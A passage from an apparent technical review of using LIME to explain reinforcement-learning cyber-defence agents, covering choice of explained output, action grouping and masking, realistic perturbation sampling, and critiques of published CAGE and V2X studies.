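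*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves a classifier's training loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine that shared amount. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that this can be exploited deliberately. A small change to an image classifier badly distorted the heatmaps based on its logits without changing its final outputs or the heatmaps based on them. A vendor could in principle alter a network-defense agent in the same way. Single logits are therefore hard to justify as the output to explain, although *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) uses them for SHAP. Q-values also have a shared part, but it reflects expected reward.

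### What a probability hides

A softmax removes the shared part, but the size of the coefficient then depends on how sharp the softmax is. The temperature τ controls this:

$$P(\text{Restore}) = \frac{e^{Q(\text{Restore})/\tau}}{e^{Q(\text{Restore})/\tau} + e^{Q(\text{Monitor})/\tau}}$$

| τ | P(Restore) at x = 0 | P(Restore) at x = 1 | Coefficient for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
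| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

As τ approaches 0, the coefficient approaches 1, which is the result for the 0/1 label. If a DQN always takes the best action, the analyst's choice of τ changes the size of the coefficient but not the agent's behavior. Multiplying every reward by 4 also leaves the best action unchanged, but it has the same effect on the softmax as cutting τ from 1 to 0.25. An analyst who adds a softmax to a DQN should therefore report τ, or explain the difference in Q-values instead.

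For a PPO agent, the softmax is part of the policy, so its outputs are the agent's actual action probabilities. They can still mislead an analyst who compares two agents, or one agent at two points in training. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applied LIME to a cyber agent's dominant action at episodes 10 and 25 of training, by which time the agent's logits ranged from about −7 to +7.5. LIME's coefficients for probabilities can grow between two points in training simply because the policy has become more certain.

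In a policy that is already almost certain, they can nearly vanish. Suppose five separate signs of compromise are all present, and Restore's logit exceeds Monitor's by

$$-5 + 3\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$$

With all five signs present, the difference in logits is 10 and the probability of Restore is 0.99995. Removing one sign lowers the difference to 7 and the probability to 0.9991. A very narrow kernel therefore gives each sign a coefficient of about 0.0009 for the probability, and an analyst might conclude that none of them matters, even though removing all five would lower the probability to 0.007. For the 0/1 label, the same kernel gives coefficients of exactly zero, because removing any one sign leaves the decision unchanged. If LIME weights all 32 possible states equally, each sign's coefficient for the probability is 0.26. For the difference in logits, each coefficient is +3 at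 any kernel width.

The cause is visible in the formula for a small change in a softmax probability, where $z_a$ is the logit of action a and $p_a$ its probability:

$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a(1-p_a)\,\bigl(\Delta z_a - \text{average change in the other logits}\bigr)$$

When $p_a$ is close to 1, the factor $p_a(1-p_a)$ is close to 0 and shrinks every coefficient. The bracket compares action a with an average of the other actions, weighted by their probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes this point about image classifiers, where explaining the probability gives a weighted contrast with the other classes and explaining the logit does not.

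Some experimental evidence supports explaining probabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the actions of game-playing agents from attributions alone. They counted each feature as a vote for the action it favoured most, giving more weight to features the agent could soon reach. Attributions for post-softmax scores predicted the agents' actions better than attributions for pre-softmax scores. But a vote like this would not detect coefficients that had all shrunk towards zero, so the result does not settle which output to explain when the policy gives one action a probability close to 1.

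### Asking why one action rather than another

People who ask why an agent isolated a host usually have an alternative in mind. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, draws on psychology research to argue that people ask "Why P rather than Q?" even when they leave Q unstated. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) calls P the fact and Q the foil. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that attributing the chosen action's score to input features does not explain why the agent chose that action over the other candidates.

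The natural output for such a question is the difference between the two actions' scores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the difference in logits for image classifiers, so that a positive attribution favours the fact over the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) breaks down Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), though only for agents with a special architecture. LIME can explain the same difference for any DQN. For a PPO agent the analyst doesn't even need the logits, because the shared part cancels:

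$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

The analyst often doesn't have to run LIME again to compare the chosen action with a new foil. If the surrogates for the two actions use the same perturbed states, weights, penalty and features, subtracting the foil's coefficients from the chosen action's gives the coefficients for the difference between the two outputs. For example, if a feature's coefficient is −8 for the chosen action and −12 for the foil, its coefficient for the difference is −8 − (−12) = +4. By default, the LIME package selects features separately for each output, so the analyst has to set `feature_selection` to `'none'` to keep the features the same.

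The choice of foil changes the explanation. Suppose a defender chooses between restoring Enterprise2, restoring Enterprise1 and monitoring, with these logits:

- Restore Enterprise2: 3 × (exploit on Enterprise2) + 2 × (scan of the operational server)
- Restore Enterprise1: 2 × (access to Enterprise1) + 2 × (scan of the operational server)
- Monitor: 2

All three signs are present. The agent restores Enterprise2 with probability 0.71, restores Enterprise1 with 0.26 and monitors with 0.04. The table gives the coefficients, which were computed with a very narrow kernel in the two probability columns.

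| Feature | Restore Enterprise2 rather than Enterprise1 (logits) | Restore Enterprise2 rather than Monitor (logits) | Probability of restoring Enterprise2 | Probability of restoring either host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit on Enterprise2 | +3 | +3 | +0.60 | +0.07 |
| Access to Enterprise1 | −2 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| Scan of the operational server | 0 | +2 | +0.13 | +0.18 |

The scan helps explain why the agent restored a host, but not which one it chose. Access to Enterprise1 affects only the choice of host. The third column combines the decision to restore with the choice of host.

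For a security team, the difference in scores between the chosen action and an alternative is usually the best output to explain when someone can name that alternative. If nobody can, the second most likely action and Monitor, which carries no penalty, are both reasonable foils. The probability of the chosen action is a good default when there is no particular alternative and the policy is not close to certain.

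### When every host has its own copy of every action

With 145 actions, there are 10,440 possible pairs of actions, and LIME on the full 52-bit observation would produce 7,540 coefficients if it explained every action separately. Many actions are also close substitutes. Suppose a scan of Enterprise1 raises the total probability of setting up a decoy there from 0.08 to 0.80, spread evenly over the eight decoy operations. The probability of each operation rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so LIME gives the scan a coefficient of only 0.09 if it explains the decoy the agent chose, but 0.72 if it explains the total for all eight.

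An analyst can group actions by type ("restore any host") or by host ("do anything to Enterprise2") and explain the group's total probability. If every explanation uses the same perturbed states and features, a group's coefficient for each feature is the sum of its members' coefficients. Q-values can't be meaningfully summed like this, so for a DQN the sensible score for a group is its highest Q-value, which belongs to the action the agent would choose from that group.

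Grouping by type hides the choice of host. In the last column of the table above, the coefficient for the exploit on Enterprise2 falls from +0.60 to +0.07, because the exploit's main effect is to move probability from one Restore action to the other. An analyst who saw only that column would think the scan mattered most. Grouping by host instead hides the choice of operation. If signs of root access shift 0.5 of the probability from Analyse to Restore on the same machine, the host's total doesn't change and the coefficient is zero, even though Restore carries a one-point penalty and wipes the decoys. It is safer to explain the group first ("why restore anything?") and then compare actions inside it ("why this host?").

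### Randomised policies and masked actions

A PPO agent usually samples its action from the probabilities it assigns, so the logged action may not be the most probable one. If an agent restored a server with probability 0.08, LIME can explain why the probability was 0.08, but the choice to restore was partly chance. An explanation of a randomised decision should therefore include the action's probability and the most likely alternatives. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) notes that the other actions are sometimes only slightly less probable than the chosen one.

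If you can observe only the agent's actions, you can sample one for each perturbed state and label it 1 if it matches the action being explained and 0 otherwise. Fitting LIME to these labels gives the same coefficients on average as fitting it to the action's probability, but with more noise. If the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, explaining the difference between the top two logits shows what the decision depended on.

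Some agents also mask invalid actions by replacing their logits with a large negative number before the softmax, which sets their probabilities to zero. Perturbing a state can change which actions are valid. Suppose Restore has probability 0.5, Isolate 0.3 and Monitor 0.2, and changing one feature makes Isolate invalid. Restore's probability rises to 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, although its logit is unchanged. LIME would then give that feature a negative coefficient for Restore because of the masking rule rather than anything the agent learned about restoring.

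To explain only the learned preferences, an analyst can keep the original observation's action mask for every perturbed state. Recomputing the mask for each state explains the deployed system, including its rules. But recomputing can introduce masked logits such as −100,000,000, and a few of these would dominate a regression on logits or their differences. Puri and colleagues compare only actions that are legal in both the original and the altered state. Similarly, an analyst explaining the difference between two actions can drop every perturbed state in which either action is masked.

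## Generating perturbed network states that could really occur

LIME's coefficients come from the policy's responses to perturbed states, whichever output an analyst explains. Tabular LIME draws each column independently, so many of those states describe networks that could not exist. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even if two features are highly correlated in the background data, "there is no trace of it" in the sample.

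A neural network returns action probabilities for any input, including an impossible one. Training never corrects its output for inputs that never occur, so that output is little evidence of how the agent behaves in use. But it can still determine a LIME coefficient if the perturbed samples include such inputs. In Sandoval and colleagues' encoding, a host's two activity bits are 00 (none), 10 (scan) or 11 (exploit), and 01 has no meaning. Suppose a policy restores Enterprise2 with probability 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9 for the three real codes, and the observation shows an exploit. With a very narrow kernel, the first bit's coefficient is 0.9 minus the probability for 01. The coefficient is therefore 0 if the neural network happens to return 0.9 for 01, and 0.85 if it returns 0.05. LIME would explain two such policies differently even if they differed only in their output for 01 and so defended the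 computer network identically.

### How a perturbed state becomes impossible

Perturbing other encodings can produce contradictions rather than meaningless codes. In *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each defender receives six flags per host. LIME can switch on both the flag that means a host has no malicious sessions and the flag that means it has a malicious session with user privileges.

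*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) concerns agents that attack networks to test them, but a defender could have a similar input. Each host has flags for whether it is reachable, discovered and compromised, and a value for the attacker's access level. Only these four host values change during a run, and they have to be consistent with each other. For example, a host can't be uncompromised while the attacker has root access to it. The operating system, services and addresses stay fixed, so a perturbed copy with a different operating system describes a different network. The input also includes flags for the outcome of the last action, and a perturbed copy could wrongly show both a success and a permission error.

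Traffic statistics must be arithmetically consistent with each other. A flow's packets per second must equal its packet count divided by its duration, and its mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum.

The order of steps in an attack rules out more combinations. In Le and Stadler's formal model, the attacker can't gain root on a host without first scanning and exploiting it. Their policy's input includes both access and scanned services, so a perturbed copy that shows root access to a server but no scanned services is impossible. In the 52-bit observation, however, user access with no current activity is possible, because the scan may have happened many turns ago.

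The network's topology also limits which perturbed copies are possible. In Le and Stadler's model, the attacker can find the operational server only after gaining root on Enterprise2, and the shortest route to exploiting the server takes 13 attacker actions. A copy in which the server is compromised and Enterprise2 is clean can't occur early in an episode, but it can occur later if the defender restores Enterprise2 after the attacker has moved on to the server. So whether a copy is possible can depend on history that isn't in the observation.

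### What share of random states is legal

The share of meaningless codes is easy to calculate once the encoding is known. In Sandoval and colleagues' version, the access field uses all four of its codes and the activity field uses three. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each host has a legal activity code with probability 3/4. For 13 hosts the probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{13} \approx 0.024$$

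About 2.4% of the samples (119 of 5,000) are legal, and the share is lower if other rules count. An exploit sets the access level to "user" or, with malicious files, "privileged". If the simulator applies these rules last, an exploit can't appear alongside "no access" or "unknown".

| Rule for each host | Legal codes out of 16 | Legal states if all bits are random |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is not 01 | 12 | 2.4% |
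| Also, an exploit implies user or privileged access | 10 | 0.22% |
| Only the five combinations in the simulator's extended developer guide | 5 | About 1 in 3.7 million |

LIME's default sampling does better than this because it follows the frequencies in the background log. If each host in the log shows a scan in 3% of observations and an exploit in 2%, the first activity bit is on 5% of the time and the second 2%. Independent draws then produce the meaningless activity code 01 with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% per host, and about 78% of the samples contain no such code.

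Most of the legal samples show little or no activity. Among 5,000 samples, the second activity bit for Enterprise2 is on in about 100. The first bit is off in 95 of these, which makes the code 01, and only five show a real exploit. LIME would therefore estimate the effect of an exploit mostly from states without a valid exploit code.

These figures assume the analyst has declared the bits as categorical. According to its documentation, LIME draws numerical features from a normal distribution. If the analyst leaves the bits undeclared and turns off binning, a bit can take a value such as 0.4 or −0.2.

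### Perturbing whole fields or whole hosts

The easiest remedy is to perturb meaningful units instead of bits. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the CAGE 2 software works out two categorical values for each host before converting them into 52 bits. The fix described earlier for the access level therefore works for the activity field too. LIME gets 26 categorical columns, two for each host, and the analyst converts each perturbed row back into bits before querying the policy, so no meaningless codes can arise. In the Enterprise2 example, the activity field now gets one coefficient of about 0.85, whatever the network returns for 01. One of the agents trained by Foley and colleagues already receives one number for activity and one for access, so LIME's columns match the fields without any conversion, though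 the analyst still has to declare them as categorical.

Contradictions between fields remain. If a host's access level is "no" or "unknown" in 90% of the log, independent draws pair an exploit with one of these levels in 1.8% of cases per host, so about 21% of the samples contain at least one such pair. Merging the two fields into one column per host, and drawing its value from that host's logged combinations, removes these pairs too. LIME can then show that Enterprise2 mattered, but not whether the policy responded to the activity or the access level. A second run that varies only Enterprise2's fields can distinguish the two. Merging columns also reduces the default kernel width from 5.41 for 52 columns to 2.70 for 13, so weights from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

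Whole-host sampling still doesn't preserve relations between hosts. Le and Stadler's attacker takes one action per turn, so it can scan or exploit only one host at a time. If nothing else causes activity, two hosts are never active at once in the log. With the frequencies above, about 14% of the copies made by whole-host sampling have activity on two or more hosts.

*Which LIME should I trust?* mentions another option, replacing a feature with a fixed reference value instead of a random one. For a host, the natural reference is 0000, meaning no activity and no access. Most of the resulting states are plausible because the defender could have produced something similar by restoring the host, though User0 is an exception. But a host already at 0000 would never change, so an analyst needs other values to test whether the operational server being at 0000 influenced a decision.

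### Drawing from states the agent visited

An analyst can also take whole observations from a log. According to *LIME and Sampling*, LIME was originally meant to perturb real data and so stay close to its distribution, but the R and Python packages work differently. *CoLIME with 2D Copulas for Reliable Local Explanations on Imbalanced Network Data* (Bacevicius, Sutiene and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called DLIME, which groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to actual records from the cluster nearest to the input. Every perturbed state is then one that occurred, and repeated runs give the same explanation because the method has no random step.

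A log may contain few observations similar to the one being explained, though, and even fewer that differ from it in only one feature. A compromise is to copy some hosts from a logged observation into the one being explained. This preserves the relations among the copied hosts and among the remaining hosts, but not between the two groups.

Choosing whose log to use is harder. If a competent defender restores Enterprise2 at the first sign of trouble, its log will rarely include root access there and may never include a compromised operational server. These are the states a security team worries about most. If the server's fields never vary in the log, LIME gives them a weight of zero. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the server, when the log has no data on how the policy responds to changes in those fields.

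Logs from a random defender would include many compromised servers, but also many situations that the deployed agent never reaches. The attacker also affects which states appear in the log. A "realistic" state can be one the network could reach, or one it does reach when this agent defends it against this attacker. The deployed agent's own log seems the better default for explaining an ordinary decision, but for an audit it makes sense to add episodes with weaker defenders and other attackers. Either way, the explanation should list the policies and attackers that produced the log.

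### Rejecting or repairing illegal states

If someone can write down the rules for a legal network state, a program can discard every sample that breaks them. When bits are drawn at random and 2.4% of the resulting states are legal, getting 5,000 legal states takes about 210,000 draws. This takes less computation than the number of draws suggests, because the policy only has to be run on the legal states. Checking one host at a time and redrawing only that host if it breaks a rule takes even less, with an average of 1.33 draws per host.

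Rejecting the code 01 leaves the other three activity codes equally likely and gives the two bits a correlation of 0.5. Because the features are no longer independent, a coefficient is no longer simply the difference between two averages.

Repairing a state means replacing the illegal code with a legal one, and the choice of replacement affects the coefficients. If the program turns 01 into 11, half of all random copies show an exploit on any given host, whereas turning 01 into 00 makes half show no activity. After each repair, the program also has to recompute which features differ from the original observation. Otherwise the surrogate's training data may mark a bit as changed when the policy received its original value.

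Rules about topology are easy to get wrong. Foley and colleagues write that the operational server can be reached only through the operational hosts, but Le and Stadler's table lists a direct connection from Enterprise2 to the server. B-line takes this direct route, so a filter based on the first description would discard real states from the most dangerous stage of its attack. Sandoval and colleagues also found connections during simulation that the network's configuration file did not imply. Before using a filter, an analyst should run it on logged observations. Any it rejects point to a mistake in the rules or an undocumented feature of the simulator.

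Someone with access to the simulator can avoid writing rules. Le and Stadler's defender already simulates each turn from possible earlier states and discards any result that doesn't match what it observed. LIME could use the discarded observations, since each could have occurred on this turn given what the defender knew. However, every sample requires a simulator step, and only a few things can change in one turn. Starting several turns earlier would give more variety but require more steps.

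### Learning the dependence: DL-LIME and a radar agent

When nobody can write exact rules, a statistical model can learn how the features vary together. Lu and colleagues did this for their radar agent, which, unlike a network security agent, faces no attacker moving through a network and has continuous inputs. The agent divides each 2.5-second cycle between scanning for new targets and tracking up to five known ones. Its state has 16 numbers: two coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, plus a variable that sets the penalty for exceeding the time budget. The tracking cost measures uncertainty about a target's position and rises with distance. Changing the coordinates and tracking cost independently can produce a distant target that is implausibly easy to track.

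Lu and colleagues' version of ordinary LIME adds independent random noise to the state, scaled to the states that the trained agent visited. Their modified method, DL-LIME, adds noise only to the 11 numbers in the state other than the five tracking costs. A neural network trained on the visited states then predicts those costs from the 11 noisy numbers. The rest of the procedure is the same.

| | Ordinary LIME | DL-LIME | The agent itself |
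|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the surrogate's actions | 2.27 | 1.95 | – |
| Average utility when the surrogate controls the radar | 40,100 | 44,900 | 43,900 |
| Share of time slots with the highest utility of the three | 11.20% | 40.23% | 48.57% |
| Seconds per decision | 0.42 | 1.70 | – |

Utility combines tracking accuracy with the area scanned. DL-LIME reduced the error by 14% and took four times as long. The error is more relevant than utility, because an explanation should match the agent, not outperform it. A perfect copy of the agent would have scored 43,900, so DL-LIME's higher utility shows that its surrogate controlled the radar well but is not evidence that it imitated the agent better. The paper gives no unit for the error. If it is in seconds, an average error of 1.95 would be very large, since tracking times can't exceed 2.5 seconds, and would be hard to reconcile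 with the paper's finding that DL-LIME's actions closely resemble the agent's.

The same idea would need some changes to work for a network defender. A model that predicts averages might return 0.3 for an exploit bit, so it would have to predict the probability of each legal code and then sample one. The model would also learn from a log, so the problems of choosing a log would remain. Its mistakes would end up in the explanation and be hard to tell apart from properties of the policy.

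### Copulas for network traffic

Bacevicius and colleagues worked on network security itself, but they explained classifiers that label traffic and not agents that act. Their method, CoLIME, uses a copula, which is a function that describes how two variables move together, separately from how each is distributed. If F₁ and F₂ convert the values of two features into percentiles, the copula C gives their joint distribution:

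$$H(x_1, x_2) = C\bigl(F_1(x_1),\, F_2(x_2)\bigr)$$

For example, flow duration and packet count may have very different distributions, while flows in the top 5% for one are usually near the top for the other. The copula captures the second fact. CoLIME works as follows:

1. It looks for pairs of features with a strong rank correlation.
2. It fits several standard copulas to a pair and keeps the best. Some allow for especially strong dependence among very high or very low values.
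3. It draws a percentile for the first feature from a narrow range around the original.
4. It draws the second feature's percentile from the distribution that the copula gives for that first value.
5. It converts both back into ordinary values, perturbs the other features as LIME normally would, and fits the surrogate.

Only the dependence within the chosen pair survives, so the other features can still contradict the pair or each other.

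The researchers tested CoLIME on two public collections of labelled traffic. The first merged CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and had about 18 million flows, and the second was a version of UNSW-NB15 with about 3.5 million. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model, both of which combine many decision trees, on each collection. They measured stability by the overlap between the features listed in repeated runs (Jaccard similarity) and fidelity by R².

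| Dataset and classifier | Jaccard similarity, LIME → CoLIME | Relative gain | R², LIME → CoLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017/2018, random forest | 0.765 → 0.807 | 5.45% | 0.112 → 0.168 |
| CIC-IDS2017/2018, XGBoost | 0.730 → 0.758 | 3.78% | 0.040 → 0.049 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.580 → 0.593 | 2.12% | 0.100 → 0.130 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.581 → 0.592 | 1.95% | 0.100 → 0.160 |

The gains in stability are small. Bacevicius and colleagues emphasise the fidelity gains of 22% to 60%, but fidelity was very low to begin with, and even with CoLIME the surrogate reproduces at most 17% of the local variation in the classifier's output. They also say that the fidelity intervals on the merged data do not overlap substantially, but the intervals in their table do. For XGBoost, the average interval is 0.013 to 0.064 with LIME and 0.017 to 0.085 with CoLIME.

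The linear surrogate may have limited these explanations more than the sampling did. When the researchers replaced it with one that averages the outputs of the nearest samples, fidelity rose to at least 0.58, though training took over 30 times as long. However, averaging doesn't produce coefficients, so it isn't a direct substitute.

Copulas also suit continuous measurements better than the short codes in a CAGE observation. Each code has only three or four possible values, so an analyst can count how often each combination occurs and sample from the counts. Bacevicius and colleagues mention other variants that train a generative network to produce realistic samples. These variants can cover many features at once, but they need more training and have to be rebuilt for each dataset.

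### The dispute over realistic sampling

All these remedies assume that realistic samples give better explanations, but researchers disagree about this. Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that LIME gives no weight to unused features applies to independent sampling. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), argues that matching the distribution of the data is not very important, because sampling is meant to explore how the model behaves around the input. Lu et al. and Bacevicius et al. hold that unrealistic samples make explanations less reliable.

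For example, two alerts on a server, A and B, might always be on or off together. One policy depends only on A, restoring the server with probability 0.9 if A is on and 0.1 if it is off. A second policy depends only on B in the same way. Both alerts are on in the observation being explained.

| Samples | Policy that uses only A | Policy that uses only B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: all four combinations | A: +0.8, B: 0 | A: 0, B: +0.8 |
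| Realistic: both on or both off | A: +0.4, B: +0.4 | A: +0.4, B: +0.4 |

With realistic samples, any two coefficients that add up to 0.8 fit perfectly, and the ridge penalty splits the total evenly. LIME therefore gives weight to an alert that the policy ignores. Sampling the alerts independently identifies the right one, but only by using combinations that never occur. The two policies behave identically in every real situation.

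If the alerts sometimes disagree, the problem can almost disappear. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, a ridge penalty of 1 and disagreement in just 1% of the samples, the coefficients for the first policy are about 0.78 and 0.02. This works because the policy's rule is linear. A derived alert can distort the explanation much more. Many security systems raise an "incident" when two other alerts fire together. If a policy restores the server when both original alerts fire and ignores the incident flag, its rule contains an interaction that a linear surrogate can't express from those alerts alone. The incident flag matches that interaction exactly in realistic samples, so LIME would give the flag about +0.8 and the original alerts almost nothing, with an R² close to 1, and adding more samples would not correct this.

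The case for independent sampling doesn't apply to meaningless codes such as 01, which an analyst should always exclude. No attacker or broken sensor can make the simulator output 01, so the policy's response to it isn't informative. Whether to include combinations that are merely absent from the log depends on what the analyst wants to know. To find out what the agent responded to last night, the analyst can merge A and B into one column, which gets a coefficient of +0.8 but doesn't show which alert the policy uses. Predicting what happens if an intruder disables alert A requires keeping the alerts separate and including samples in which they disagree, because only those samples can show that the two policies behave very differently in that case.

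## What studies of security agents have found with LIME

Very few researchers have applied LIME to a security agent's policy. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most explanation work in cybersecurity deals with static predictions rather than policies that act over time. Three studies give enough detail to examine, two on a defender in CAGE Challenge 2 and one on a defender for vehicle networks. Some other papers look like further examples but are not.

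### An early case that is hard to classify

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) covers 59 papers, only two of which concern communication networks. In one of these, Li and colleagues defended edge devices (small computers at the outskirts of a network) against advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay hidden for a long time). According to the review, they used a double DQN, which is less prone than a DQN to overestimating Q-values, as the defender and explained its actions with LIME. The review does not report which features LIME identified, how many cases it explained, or whether the explanations were checked.

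The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper, *Explainable Intelligence-Driven Defense Mechanism Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, doesn't mention LIME. It describes a defence strategy based on game theory and threat intelligence, and a reinforcement learning scheme that allocates the devices' limited computing resources. According to the abstract, AI's lack of explanations harms the detection model, and the paper offers explanations for designing both the strategy and the resource allocation. The paper may therefore have used LIME to explain the double DQN, the detection model or something else. Neither the abstract nor the review specifies which, so the paper can't count as evidence about using LIME on policies.

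Second-hand reports can also be wrong. The second CAGE study discussed below cites *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) as earlier work that used LIME. That paper is about defenders that send each other one-bit messages, and LIME appears nowhere in its text.

### Testing whether a defender follows advice

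In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) trained PPO agents on CAGE Challenge 2 with help from a teacher, an agent they had already trained for 100 episodes. In one version, they added the teacher's recommended action to the learner's observation and used LIME to find out whether the learner was using it.

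They encoded the recommendation as a one-hot code (one position per action, with a 1 for the recommended action and 0 everywhere else), as a single number between 0 and 1, and as seven bits. For each of the three encodings, they saved the policy network at eight points between episodes 1 and 500 and explained the same state each time, for a total of 24 explanations.

In a follow-up, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, kept the one-hot code. They added either bonus rewards for following the advice or a mask that forced the agent to follow it early in training. This gave 16 more explanations, again of a single state. (The language model in the title played no part in these tests, because the teacher was again a trained agent.)

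The table shows the most informative results from both studies.

| Form of the advice | Episode | LIME weight | Rank among features | Recommended action in the agent's top four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 300 | +0.313 | 3 | No |
| One-hot | 500 | +0.249 | 2 | No |
| Single number | 500 | −0.076 | 20 | Yes, first |
| One-hot with bonus rewards | 200 | +0.114 | 4 | No |
| One-hot with bonus rewards | 300 | +0.022 | 60 | Yes, second |
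| One-hot with mask | 1 | +0.0000007 | 82 | Yes, third |

Neither study found evidence that the agent had learned to follow the recommendation. The recommended action was among the agent's four most likely actions in only three of the 40 explanations, and in those three the recommendation had little weight.

This conclusion is probably right, but the rewards support it better than LIME does. Over ten runs of 500 episodes, agents that received the teacher's recommendations as an input did no better than agents without a teacher. The recommendations themselves were useful, since agents that Tholl and colleagues trained directly to imitate the teacher matched its performance by about episode 20, while unaided agents needed about 110.

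The LIME weights are harder to interpret because they concern the action that the agent selected. At episode 500, the weight of +0.249 seems to mean that the teacher's recommendation made the agent more likely to take a different action, which is still a response to the teacher. Explaining the probability of the recommended action, whatever the agent chose, would be a better test of whether the agent follows advice.

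There is also a hint in the follow-up that the agent used the advice a little. The active position of the one-hot code ranked about 40th out of 132 features on average, while a random feature would average 66.5. This could easily be a coincidence, because the data cover a single state and the checkpoints come from the same training runs.

Sampling features independently often produces invalid one-hot codes. If the ordinary observation has 52 bits, the other 80 features each represent an action the teacher can recommend, and every real input contains exactly one recommendation. If the teacher recommends each action equally often, about 37% of the perturbed states contain exactly one recommendation, 37% contain none, and 26% contain two or more.

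The background table is also small for this purpose. Tholl and colleagues used 500 observations, so each of the 80 recommendations would appear about six times on average. If the current recommendation were missing from the table, only the original observation would contain it, and the recommendation's coefficient would depend on a single query to the policy. Merging the 80 positions into one column, as with the access bits, would prevent the contradictory states, but the table would still need to be larger.

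### Beliefs about the attacker in a vehicle network

*Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* makes the fullest use of LIME on a security policy. Its defender, Q-BIRD, protects simulated vehicles that exchange safety messages with each other and with roadside units. At each step, it chooses to monitor, alert, throttle or isolate.

The attacker has a hidden intent (benign, probing, attack or evasion) that changes in response to the defence. The policy is a normal PPO network that receives 12 numbers. Eight describe the traffic, and four are beliefs, meaning the probabilities that the defender gives to the four intents. Q-BIRD stores a complex number for each intent and squares its magnitude to get the probability. It uses this method instead of an ordinary Bayesian update to keep the defender from becoming certain too early.

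The researchers explained 80 test cases and report four findings from LIME:

- Belief in probing was the most stable influence in favour of Alert and Throttle.
- Isolate required belief and traffic indicators to agree.
- Belief in evasion counted against Monitor, even when the traffic looked benign.
- The coefficients of beliefs varied less than those of traffic features.

SHAP also found that the beliefs contributed most. The third method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients to measure how strongly each input affects a network's internal activity. By this measure, beliefs mattered about as much as traffic features in Q-BIRD, but only about half as much in a PPO agent with Bayesian beliefs.

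The researchers state that these analyses "do not prove causality", but take them as evidence that the policy uses its beliefs and not only raw traffic. That general conclusion seems reasonable. Their main experiment also suggests that beliefs are useful, since average damage was 52 for a PPO agent without beliefs, 36 with Bayesian beliefs and 28 for Q-BIRD. But they trained each agent separately, so we can't tell from these figures which belief influenced a particular decision.

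The detailed LIME findings are less well supported. Testing covered 160,000 decisions (10 random seeds, 80 episodes per seed and 200 steps per episode), but the researchers don't explain how they picked the 80 cases. They also report no kernel width, R² or repeated runs for LIME.

The claim about Isolate is a particular problem because it describes an interaction, which a linear surrogate can't express. Suppose belief and traffic can each be high or low, equally often, and both are high in the case being explained. One policy isolates with probability 0.9 if both are high and 0.1 otherwise. A second policy isolates with probability 0.9 if at least one is high and 0.1 if both are low.

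| Policy | Coefficient for belief | Coefficient for traffic | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Needs either | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

These results weight all four combinations equally. At LIME's default width for 12 features, the coefficients are 0.41 for the first policy and 0.39 for the second, so the policies are still almost indistinguishable. Two positive coefficients therefore don't show that Isolate needs both signals. A better test would lower the belief alone, then the traffic indicators alone, and check whether either change stops the agent from isolating.

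The researchers also say that the steadier belief coefficients directly explain why damage varied less under Q-BIRD. But LIME describes how the policy reacts around 80 observations, while damage also depends on what the attacker does. Their figures also conflict. The variance of damage falls from 12.0 with Bayesian beliefs to 6.0 with Q-BIRD in the results table, but from 37.054 to 3.636 in the discussion. The discussion also lists a fully specified packet-level simulation as future work, although the researchers report using a packet-level simulator in their experiments. Parts of the text may date from an earlier experiment, which would leave it unclear which version of the agent LIME explained.

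### What a weight on a belief means

A belief is a derived feature, because the defender computes it from other data before the policy receives it. If LIME gives belief in probing a large weight for Throttle, a security analyst will want to know why the defender believed the attacker was probing. LIME can't explain this when it treats the belief as a basic input.

The simulation's likelihood table makes the missing step visible. It gives the probability of each kind of observation for each intent. A burst anomaly, for example, has probability 0.10 if the intent is benign, 0.50 for probing, 0.20 for attack and 0.15 for evasion. If all four intents start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

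$$P(\text{probing} \mid \text{burst}) = \frac{0.50}{0.10 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15} \approx 0.53$$

The other rows below follow in the same way. Q-BIRD's own update would give different numbers.

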